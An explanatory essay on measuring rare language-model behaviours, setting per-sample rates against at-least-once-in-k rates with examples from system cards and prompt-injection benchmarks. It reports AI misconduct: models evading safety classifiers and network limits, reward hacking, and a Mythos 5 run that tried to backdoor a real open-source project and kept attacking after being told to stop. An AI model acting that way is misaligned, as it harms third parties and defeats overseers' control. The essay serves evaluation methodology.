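# Per-sample rates and at-least-once-in-k rates for rare model behaviors

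## How a model behavior is sampled, judged and counted

A language model samples its answer at random from many possible ones, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a troubling one the next. Measuring how often a model lies, cheats on a test or obeys an attacker therefore requires running it many times and counting the outputs that show the behavior. The per-sample rate is the probability that a single output shows the behavior. The at-least-once rate is the probability that at least one of k outputs shows it, where the tester chooses k.

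The per-sample rate and the at-least-once-in-k rate can look like descriptions of different models. If a behavior has a per-sample rate of 0.1%, a single output avoids it with probability 0.999, and a thousand outputs all avoid it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 36.8%. The probability that it appears at least once in a thousand outputs is therefore about 63.2%. Both 0.1% and 63.2% are correct, but a reader may be reassured by seeing only the first or alarmed by seeing only the second.

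Safety reports use both per-sample and at-least-once rates. Anthropic gives both in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that sets out what it measured before releasing the model. Some of the tests cover prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while it works, such as an email it is summarising. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. In a coding environment with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The card gives only a per-sample rate for the model's attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, which Anthropic saw in "less than 0.01% of monitored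 completions".

Not every developer publishes both kinds of rate. In a June 2026 comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for prompt injection at several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta gave no multi-attempt figures. Independent trackers also mix the two kinds. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker put the lowest rate of reward hacking (cheating to get a good score without doing the task) at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and the lowest rate of successful prompt injection at 2.3% within 15 attempts. The 0.8% is presumably an average over repeated runs, since one scenario in 25 would already be 4%. The 2.3% is an at-least-once rate with k = 15, so the two figures don't show which behavior is more common.

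### Sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. Because each draw is random, two outputs that first differ at the tenth token may have little in common by the hundredth.

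In a simplified example, a coding assistant has to make a failing test pass. At some point in its reply, it either goes on to repair the program, with probability 99%, or turns to the test itself, with probability 1%. If it turns to the test, it then deletes it 10% of the time, so the rate of test deletion is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Real outputs branch at hundreds of places, and the rate is the total probability of all the outputs that end in the behavior, however they are worded. Nobody can list all of these outputs, so testers have to sample.

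Temperature divides the logits before they become probabilities. Low values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and higher values leave more for unlikely ones. A rate therefore applies to a model at a given temperature, and a tester who changes the temperature measures a different rate.

A sample, or attempt, is one independent output drawn from a model for one prompt. For an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, a sample is one complete run, which can be expensive. In one test, Anthropic had a version of Opus 5 without the usual safety training manage a simulated influence campaign lasting several weeks. Each full campaign was one sample, and Anthropic ran eight per scenario at each level of difficulty. Eight runs can show what the model typically does, but they would most likely miss a behavior that occurs once in a thousand runs.

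### The judge

An output is text or, for an agent, a series of actions. A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether the output shows the behavior. A sample judged to show the behavior is a hit.

Programs can judge some behaviors. Unit tests judge computer code by running it and comparing what it does with what it should do. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program inside the simulated environment checks whether the injected instruction took effect. It is harder to automate judging whether a reply is deceptive or gives real help with something harmful, and there is soon more output than people can read. For Opus 5, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of targeted evaluation transcripts, and its experts reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand. Judge models assess much of the output that programs and people don't.

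A judge model often returns a score on a scale, and the tester must choose the lowest score that counts as a hit. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model under evaluation privately believed it was being tested and that this belief shaped its behavior. A score of 2 to 5 meant weak evidence, or awareness unconnected to the model's behavior. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher. A threshold of 2 would have given a figure at least as high, and probably higher.

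The choice of judge can matter even more than the choice of cut-off. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. One judge was a keyword rule that counted any answer without a listed refusal expression as a hit. Under this rule, the at-least-once rate at k = 100, meaning the share of requests with at least one hit in 100 answers, was 100%. Under manual inspection of the same answers, it was only about 42%. The example responses included incoherent texts that merely contained words related to the request.

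### From a count to a rate

If the judge finds c hits in n samples, the share c/n estimates the true rate. The true rate is the value that c/n would approach if sampling continued forever, so nobody can observe it directly.

Imagine a coin that lands heads, on average, once in a thousand flips, with heads standing for the behavior. Someone flips it 1,000 times. If every flip has the same probability p of heads and no flip affects another, the number of heads follows the binomial distribution:

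P(c heads in n flips) = C(n,c) × p^c × (1−p)^(n−c)

Here p^c is the probability that c particular flips all land heads, (1−p)^(n−c) is the probability that all the others land tails, and C(n,c) is the number of ways to choose which c of the n flips land heads. For the rarely-heads coin, the formula gives no heads 36.8% of the time, one head 36.8%, two heads 18.4%, and three or more 8.0%. So more than a third of the people who flip this same coin will record a rate of 0%, and about one in twelve will record 0.3% or more.

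Evaluations often have far fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Anthropic ran each prompt 10 times, for 1,220 runs in all, to test how Opus 5 handles malicious and benign requests in its coding tool. If the true rate of a behavior on a prompt is 1%, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in any of the 10 runs.

The expectation of an estimate is its average over endless repetitions of the whole experiment. If a coin lands heads 0.1% of the time, the expected number of heads in 1,000 flips is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the expected share of heads is 0.1%, the same as the true rate. The bias of an estimate is the gap between its expectation and the true value, and an estimate with no bias is called unbiased.

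A stopping rule that looks reasonable can bias the estimated rate. Suppose a tester flips until the first head, stops, and reports one divided by the number of flips. About one tester in ten gets a head within the first 100 flips and reports 1% or more, which pulls up the average. The expected report is 0.69%, almost seven times the true rate of 0.1%. People testing attacks are also tempted to stop at the first success, because continuing seems pointless once an attack has worked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, recommends that reports state the policy used when an attack succeeds early.

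Variance is the average squared distance between an estimate and its expectation. For the share c/n it equals p(1−p)/n. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the rate. For 1,000 flips of the coin it is about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate itself, and for 100,000 flips it falls to 0.01. Extra flips reduce variance but don't correct a biased rule. If a million testers stop at their first head and average their reports, the result will be very close to 0.69% instead of 0.1%.

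Anthropic tested Opus 5 against attacks in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. Without extended thinking, 0.39% of attempts succeeded with no extra safeguards and 0.43% succeeded with them. These are 11 and 12 successes out of 2,800 attempts, from 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. The standard deviation of such a count is a little over three, so Anthropic rightly calls the difference indistinguishable from noise.

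### Independence

The binomial formula assumed that flips are independent, meaning that knowing how one landed does not change the odds for the next. Samples for one prompt come close to independence when each starts from the same text in a fresh session, since nothing carries over between sessions. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on the randomness of attack results, formally assumes that each prompt has its own fixed probability of success and that attempts on it are independent yes-or-no draws with that probability.

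The qualification "on that prompt" matters because, when a tester does not know how susceptible a prompt is, a hit suggests that the prompt is one of the susceptible ones and makes a second hit more likely.

In Anthropic's coding test, the 200 attempts per scenario came from an automated attacker that Gray Swan's tool had optimised on earlier models over the same 40 scenarios. Such attempts need not be independent or equally likely to succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that repeated near-duplicates, independently sampled variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves as the number of attempts grows, and recommends that any report state how varied the attempts were.

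### Where "at least one of k" came from

Counting a success within k tries entered this literature through code generation. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) generated C++ programs from line-by-line descriptions. Their system could try several candidate programs, and in each trial it compiled one candidate and ran it on test cases. They measured the "success rate at B", the fraction of program descriptions for which the system produced an accepted program within B trials. The top-ranked candidate succeeded about a quarter of the time, and their best method reached 44.7% with 100 trials. These trials were not independent samples, because the system tried candidates in order from most to least probable.

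*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. A problem counted as solved if any of k programs sampled from the model passed its unit tests. The paper called this metric pass@k and credited it to Kulal and colleagues. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Because the paper used random samples instead of the ranked search, pass@k is an at-least-once rate in the sense defined above, and pass@1 is the per-sample rate averaged over problems.

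That average covers a wide range. For three example problems, Chen and colleagues give the probability that one sample passes as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. They drew 200 samples per problem for their pass@k figures, so if the 0.005 comes from those samples, it reflects a single passing sample. They also warned that drawing exactly k samples and checking for a pass can have high variance, and instead used the subset estimator, which makes better use of a larger batch of samples.

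Counting a problem as solved when one program in a hundred works makes sense only if someone can find that program. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one working program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems, but without the tests, picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%.

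Like the oracle, an attacker who can read every reply needs only one success and can discard the failures. People who test attacks therefore also use the at-least-once rate, which they call ASR@k, the attack success rate within k attempts. *The Great Pretender* instead counts a prompt as successfully attacked only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable the attack is. This is the all-k rate, written pass^k when the behavior being counted is success on a task. It can only fall as k grows, while the at-least-once rate can only rise.

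## One prompt: the rate per sample and the chance of at least one in k

The calculation that turned 0.1% into 63.2% works for any per-sample rate p and any number k of independent samples from one prompt. Two samples both avoid the behavior with probability (1−p)², and k samples all avoid it with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one hit is whatever remains:

P(at least one hit in k samples) = 1 − (1−p)^k

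| Per-sample rate p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Moving one row down and one column to the right barely changes the chance of at least one occurrence, because when p is small, that chance depends almost entirely on the product kp. It is about 9.5% when kp is 0.1 and about 63% when kp is 1.

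When kp is small, the chance of at least one hit is roughly kp. With p = 0.01% and k = 100, kp is 1% and the exact answer is 0.995%. The approximation is always too high, because it counts a batch with two hits twice. The error is never more than (kp)²/2, which is half a percentage point when kp is 0.1. At kp = 1, the approximation gives 100%, but the true figure is about 63%.

*LaCache* (2026), a paper on systems that store a model's answers and reuse them for similar questions, includes an example between these extremes. An attacker plants entries in the store, each with about a 0.42% chance of getting past the system's checks. For 50 entries, the formula gives 19.0%, while kp gives 21%. A simulation with 20,000 random draws of 50 entries each also gave 19.0%. The simulation drew entries independently, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is no evidence that a real attacker's entries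 would be independent.

Turning the formula round gives the number of samples needed to reach a target chance q of at least one hit:

k = ln(1−q) / ln(1−p)

At a per-sample rate p of 0.1%, a tester needs 693 samples for a 50% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, 2,995 for a 95% chance and 4,603 for a 99% chance. For small p these numbers are close to 0.69/p, 3/p and 4.6/p, so a behavior ten times rarer takes about ten times as many samples. For a 95% chance of seeing a 0.01% behavior, a tester needs about 30,000 samples of that one prompt.

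### Expected hits and the all-k rate

People sometimes confuse the at-least-once rate with two other quantities that depend on p and k. The expected number of hits in k samples is kp. The all-k rate, the chance that every sample is a hit, is p^k.

With p = 10% and k = 10, the expected number of hits is 1, but 34.9% of batches have none, so the at-least-once rate is 65.1%. The all-k rate is one in ten billion.

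The expected number of hits is the right quantity when harms add up. If an assistant answers a million questions a day and invents a refund policy in 0.01% of its answers, the company has about 100 wrong answers a day to correct. If the developer halves the rate, the company has about 50. The at-least-once rate is useless for judging this improvement because it is practically 100% before and after.

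The at-least-once rate is the relevant number for a harm that matters even if it happens only once, such as an agent deleting a company's only backup. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider such harms in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they point out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. They call a prompt's per-sample rate its elicitation probability, and found many prompts where it was below 1% but not zero. Even a prompt that the model refused in most samples sometimes produced useful instructions. Whether a single hit in a test should count as a finding is a separate dispute, which depends partly on how often judges make mistakes.

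When reliability matters, the relevant rate is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time completes ten independent attempts in a row only 34.9% of the time. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) note in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that pass^k equals pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, when k = 1. At k = 10, this agent's pass@k is almost 100%.

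The 34.9% figure is both the chance that a 90% agent succeeds ten times out of ten and the chance of no hits in ten samples at a 10% rate of harm, since both are 0.9^10. A promise that a model will behave well in all of the next k uses is a claim about the all-k rate of good behavior, which is one minus the at-least-once rate of bad behavior.

### When samples are not independent

Tironi and colleagues list the assumption of independence among the limitations of their method. Without that assumption, the expected number of hits in k samples that each have rate p is still kp, because expected values add even when the samples influence each other. The at-least-once rate can't be lower than p, since the first sample alone has that chance, and it can't be higher than kp. For p = 1% and k = 10, it lies between 1% and 10%. Independence gives 9.6%, so dependence between samples can lower the rate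 a lot but raise it only slightly.

**Repeated draws at fixed settings.** Answers from fresh sessions are close to independent if the prompt, model version and temperature stay the same. The 100-answer experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* fits this description, except that the paper lists a random seed of 0 among its settings. A seed is the starting point for the software's random numbers, so software that returns to the same seed before every answer will normally give the same answer every time. The answers in this experiment must have varied, because under the keyword rule single answers to the 50 requests produced no hits, while every request had a hit within 100 answers.

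**Cached or seeded outputs.** If the seed resets for each attempt, or if a service stores the first answer and returns it to everyone who asks the same question, then k attempts are k copies of one sample. At a rate of 1%, ten copies give at least one hit 1% of the time. The expected number of hits is still 0.1, because on average one batch in a hundred contains ten hits. The all-k rate is also 1%, compared with 0.01^10 for ten independent samples. Prompt caching, a common feature of commercial services, reuses only the processing of the input, so each answer is still a fresh random draw.

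If an attacker learns from failures, the success rate changes from one attempt to the next. Let q_j be the chance that attempt j succeeds after all earlier attempts have failed. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then 1 − (1−q_1)(1−q_2)…(1−q_k). If the attacker starts at 1% and gains a percentage point after each failure, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 43.5%. A tester who measured only the first attempt and assumed a constant 1% rate would predict 9.6%.

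*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on extracting training text from models, proves that if the best possible single attempt succeeds with probability p*, no strategy of k attempts, even an adaptive one, can succeed with probability above 1 − (1−p*)^k. In the example, if the best single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the limit is 65.1%. An attacker who knew the best attempt could reach this limit by repeating it. In practice, p* is hard to determine because it is the maximum over everything an attacker could send, and testers measure only the attempts they thought of.

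**Attempts within one conversation.** The limit also depends on the attempts being independent. In a conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of the input for the next one. A refusal on the first request may make a second refusal more likely, or the user may build on something the model has already conceded. Five requests in one conversation are therefore not five samples of one prompt. It is safer to count the whole conversation as one sample and record whether the behavior appeared anywhere in it.

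An incident in July 2026 shows how much the earlier text can matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise when Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from a summary of its earlier work, with simulated tools in place of the real internet. They edited the summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, the model kept attacking in every sample they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it kept attacking in 3 of 25 samples.

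All of these samples came from the same model and nearly the same text, yet adding one section moved the rate from 100% of the observed samples to 12%, so each rate applies only to the particular text that produced it. In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% is the chance of an attack once a run has reached that point. The chance for a fresh run is 83% multiplied by the chance of reaching that point, plus the chance of attacking by some other route.

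### What counts as one sample

An agent's rate of a behavior can be calculated with different denominators, such as runs or actions. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs for the whole exercise. The rate per run is 10/122, or 8.2%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16 unsanctioned actions per run, which is an expected count, not a probability. A rate per action would require the total number of actions the agents took, which the report doesn't give. That total must be large, since the timeline of the most serious run, reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026), covers 34.5 hours, so the rate per action would be far below 8.2%.

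The 8.2% is already a kind of at-least-once rate. Each run contains many actions, and AISI's count of 10 includes a run once whether the agent crossed the line one time or several. If a run consisted of 1,000 independent actions, a rate of about 0.009% per action would produce 8.2% per run. Per-sample and at-least-once rates for an agent are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says what counts as a sample.

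The actions were not independent either. AISI describes the 19 cases as clustering into a few connected behaviors, most of them from one sustained effort by one agent. The run counts support this. AISI counted 17 actions by Mythos 5 in 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they came from nine of those runs. If the 17 actions had been spread at random over the 43 runs, about 14 runs would have had at least one.

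The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The 122 runs did not all start from the same prompt, because some had a faulty task prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Putting 8.2% into the formula gives a 57% chance of at least one affected run in ten, but that figure is not reliable for a new set of runs.

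The pooled rate also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 had 9 affected runs in 43 (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 in 35 (3%), and the other five models had none in 44. Headlines that compare 17 actions with 2 are even harder to interpret. As The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out, that comparison is "a count, not a rate", and AISI hasn't established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

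A wider search can make the same incidents look thousands of times rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate set of cases in which the company's models broke into real systems. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which makes four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The first scan covered hacking tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. The second included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as the logs of subagents, the helpers a model starts for parts of a task. Most of the added transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a break-in, and the models hadn't become safer between the scans. The one-in-47,000 figure is more useful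 to someone planning another hacking test, though it leaves out the group of transcripts in which the fourth incident turned up.

The choice of unit matters just as much for a capability. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an earlier Mythos model was the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 runs. A run counts as finished only if the model completes all 32 steps, so each finish is an all-k event over steps. The claim that the model was first requires only one finished run in ten, so it is an at-least-once statement over runs.

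The observed rate per run is 30%, but with only ten runs the exact 95% interval goes from about 7% to 65%. Ten runs would produce three or more finishes only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 6.7%, and three or fewer equally rarely if it were 65.2%. The chance of at least one finish in ten independent tries is therefore anywhere from about 50% to almost 100%.

Whether a model is the first to finish the network also depends on how many runs the other models had. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten at the full budget, and several older models had five. A model that finishes 10% of the time would fail in all ten runs 35% of the time, and in all five 59% of the time, so one of the older models may have been able to finish but failed in every run it had. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic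 Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The interval for that result is 26% to 88%, which overlaps most of the earlier one. The newer version may well be better, and in 3 of 10 attempts it also finished a second network that the first version had not. But on the 32-step network alone, the difference between six finishes and three could easily be luck.

These rates apply only to runs of up to 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, and expected it to do better with more tokens. Runs with twice as many tokens available would probably finish more often.

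## Many prompts: why the average rate does not fix the at-least-once rate

The formula 1 − (1−p)^k applies to a single prompt with per-sample rate p. A safety test usually covers dozens or hundreds of prompts, each with its own rate, and the main reported figure is the mean of these rates. Putting that mean into the formula gives the right at-least-once rate only if every prompt has the same rate. Otherwise the result is too high, sometimes by a factor of sixty.

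Suppose the average per-sample rate across prompts is 1% and a tester draws 100 samples from each prompt. If every prompt has a rate of 1%, each has a 63.4% chance of producing the behavior at least once, so the at-least-once rate is 63.4%. If instead one prompt in a hundred always produces the behavior and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but the at-least-once rate is only 1%, however many samples the tester draws.

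The table adds two cases in between. The mean per-sample rate is 1% in every row.

| Per-prompt rates | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| Half the prompts 2%, the rest 0 | 1% | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| One prompt in ten 10%, the rest 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| One prompt in a hundred 100%, the rest 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

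A tester who draws one sample per prompt expects hits on 1% of prompts in all four cases, and so can't tell the cases apart however many prompts the test includes. At k = 10, the at-least-once rates in the first two rows are still similar. By k = 1,000, the rates in the last three rows have each reached a ceiling, the share of prompts that can show the behavior at all.

Pass rates can vary widely within a real prompt set. Chen and colleagues' three example programming problems had per-sample pass rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, which average about 36%. Applying the formula to that average gives a 98.8% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts. Calculated separately, the chances for the three problems are almost 100%, 84.5% and 4.9%, which average 63.1%.

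### Why spread lowers the at-least-once rate

If two prompts each have a rate of 1%, each has a 63.4% chance of at least one hit in 100 samples. If their rates are instead 0% and 2%, the average rate is still 1%, but the first prompt's chance falls to zero. The second prompt's chance rises only to 86.7%, because it was already more likely than not to show the behavior. The average chance therefore drops from 63.4% to 43.4%.

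The same thing happens with any set of unequal rates, because the curve f(p) = 1 − (1−p)^k is concave: it rises steeply at first and then flattens. Its slope at p is k(1−p)^(k−1), which is k when p is 0 and shrinks as p grows. Jensen's inequality is a theorem about such curves. For a concave function, the average of f over a set of values is never more than f of their average. Applied here, it puts an upper limit on the at-least-once rate, and a lower limit follows from the fact that k samples from a prompt are at least as likely to contain a hit as one sample is. With p as the mean of the per-prompt rates:

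p ≤ at-least-once rate ≤ 1 − (1−p)^k

For k of 2 or more, the average at-least-once rate equals its upper limit only if all prompts have the same per-sample rate, and its lower limit only if every prompt has a per-sample rate of exactly 0 or 1. The difference between the upper limit and the actual average at-least-once rate is called the Jensen gap.

At k = 2 the gap has a simple exact form. A prompt with rate p_i has a chance of 2p_i − p_i² of at least one hit in two samples. Averaging over prompts gives 2p minus the mean of the squares, and the mean of the squares equals p² plus the variance of the rates. So:

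at-least-once rate at k = 2 is 1 − (1−p)² − variance of the per-prompt rates

When one prompt in a hundred always shows the behavior and the rest never do, the variance of the per-prompt rates is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99%. The formula for equal rates gives 1.99% at k = 2, and subtracting the variance leaves the correct 1%.

Spread in rates across prompts doesn't change the expected number of hits, which averages kp per prompt. It concentrates the hits on fewer prompts, and a second or third hit on the same prompt doesn't raise the at-least-once rate. Dividing kp by the at-least-once rate gives the average number of hits among batches of k samples with at least one hit. If this number is well above what equal rates would produce, the hits are concentrated on a few prompts.

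### The same prompt again, or a new one each time

Everything so far concerns repeated samples from the same prompt. A tester could instead draw a new random prompt for every sample. The chance of at least one hit in n samples is then exactly 1 − (1−p)^n, however much the rate varies between prompts.

Suppose we pick a prompt at random and draw one sample from it. The chance of a hit is the average of the per-prompt rates, weighted by how often each prompt comes up, which is p by definition. The chance of a miss is therefore 1 − p. If we repeat this n times, picking each prompt independently, the chance of n misses is (1−p)^n. The spread of the per-prompt rates does not matter because each pick contributes only one sample.

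Suppose 1% of prompts have a rate of 0.5 and the rest have a rate of 0, so the mean is 0.5%. One hundred random prompts with one sample each give a 39.4% chance of at least one hit. One hundred samples from a single random prompt give a 1% chance, because 99% of prompts never show the behavior. Ten random prompts with ten samples each give 9.6%. If a tester only wants to know whether the behavior ever occurs, using new prompts is never worse on average than repeating old ones. But by sampling each prompt only once, the tester won't learn what happens when someone repeats a request.

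The calculation assumes that the prompts are picked at random from a large population. A benchmark is usually a fixed list, and running each of its prompts once gives a different answer. If one prompt in a list of 100 has a rate of 0.5 and the rest have a rate of zero, a single pass has a 50% chance of a hit. This is higher than 39.4% because 100 random picks include no such prompt 36.6% of the time, while the list always includes one. For a fixed list with a given average rate, spread in the rates can only raise the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in a pass, since the product of the miss probabilities is largest when they are all equal, but it lowers the at-least-once rate per prompt.

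A user who presses "regenerate" samples again from the same prompt. A million customers who each ask one question are much closer to fresh prompts, the case that Jones and colleagues' deployment forecasts cover. If one customer rewords a question five times, the rewordings are different prompts, but their rates are probably similar, so the chance of at least one hit lies somewhere between the same-prompt and fresh-prompt calculations.

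### An attacker who picks the prompt

An attacker can choose which prompts to use. If the attacker knows which prompts have a rate of 0.5, one attempt succeeds half the time, and seven attempts succeed at least once 99.2% of the time. In the same population, 100 attempts at a randomly drawn prompt succeed at least once 1% of the time. The attacker's chance of success depends on the highest rate among the prompts they can use, and the mean is almost irrelevant.

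Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5 has the same structure. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, so its rate was about 7.5%. The other 13 had no successes in 200 attempts each. If every scenario had a rate of 0.54%, about two-thirds of them would have had at least one success in 200 attempts. An attacker whose target resembles the weak scenario should expect a success rate closer to 7.5% than 0.54%, while an attacker facing one of the others may have almost no chance.

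A first success also identifies a weak prompt. In the example with 1% of prompts at 0.5, a random prompt has a 0.5% chance of producing a hit on one sample. Once a prompt has produced a hit, its next sample has a 50% chance, because only the susceptible prompts can produce hits. For an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the prompts, the average rate therefore applies only until the first success.

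### Rankings that reverse as k grows

A model with a lower average per-sample rate can have a higher at-least-once rate if its rate varies less across prompts. Suppose model A has a rate of 1% on every prompt, and model B has a rate of 40% on one prompt in twenty and 0% on the rest, for a mean of 2%.

| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
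| Model B | 2.0% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Model A looks safer for up to four attempts at the same prompt, and model B looks safer from five onwards. Which one is preferable depends on who sends the prompts. If many customers each ask one question, B produces twice as many bad answers as A, and its chance of at least one bad answer in 100 fresh random prompts is 86.7%, against 63.4% for A. If one person repeats the same request all afternoon, B gives no bad answer for 95% of requests, while A gives at least one for almost every request.

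The same reversal appears between attack methods. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested attack methods on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the Augmentation method had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM at k = 1 but was ahead by k = 15. Augmentation succeeded on 83.3% of requests within 200 attempts and 92.6% within 1,000, compared with 66.9% and 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Under a second judge, both methods had lower success rates at 200 and 1,000 attempts, but Augmentation was still ahead.

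If each ADV-LLM attempt had the same chance of success on every request, its success rate would have risen from 66.9% at 200 attempts to 99.6% at 1,000. It reached 75.2%, so many of the requests that still had no success after 200 attempts must have had much lower per-attempt rates than the others.

In this study, each attempt uses a new version of the prompt from the attack method, a new answer from the model and a new verdict from the judge. The per-prompt rate is therefore the rate for a request, averaged over all the versions the method might produce. Some versions may work far better than others, but this doesn't affect the at-least-once rate because each attempt draws a new version at random. Only differences in rate between requests create a Jensen gap.

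Reversals in developers' own tests are harder to interpret because the tests are small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, includes a computer-use test against an adaptive attacker. Without extended thinking or added safeguards, the attack success rate was lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Opus 4.5 at one attempt (19.0% against 35.4%) but higher at 200 attempts (92.9% against 85.7%). All the 200-attempt percentages in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, which matches the 14 scenarios Anthropic reported for Opus 5. If the test used those 14 scenarios, the difference at 200 attempts is 13 scenarios against 12, and one scenario could easily have gone the other way. The large gap at one attempt is much harder to attribute to chance, so at least the narrowing of the gap is probably real.

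Safeguards can also look better on one measure than on the other. In the coding test in the Opus 5 card, safeguards that inspect tool results for injected instructions reduced the success rate per attempt against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. This increase is not good evidence that the safeguards created new vulnerabilities. The per-attempt rates amount to about 36 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, and most scenarios had success rates at or near zero, so a few chance successes are enough to change the number of scenarios with at least one.

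### The formula against published figures

Some published results include both a per-attempt rate and an at-least-once rate, so we can check how far off the equal-rates formula is. The following table compares each published at-least-once rate with 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the published per-attempt rate. All the attacks are prompt injections. Most rows come from Anthropic's two system cards. The two rows for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports results on an older Gray Swan benchmark and doesn't specify whether the model had added safeguards. The other Claude results are for models without added safeguards.

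| Model and test | k | Rate per attempt | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99.2% | 63% |
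| Sonnet 5, browser | 10 | 0.93% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 31.4% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | almost 100% | 78.6% |

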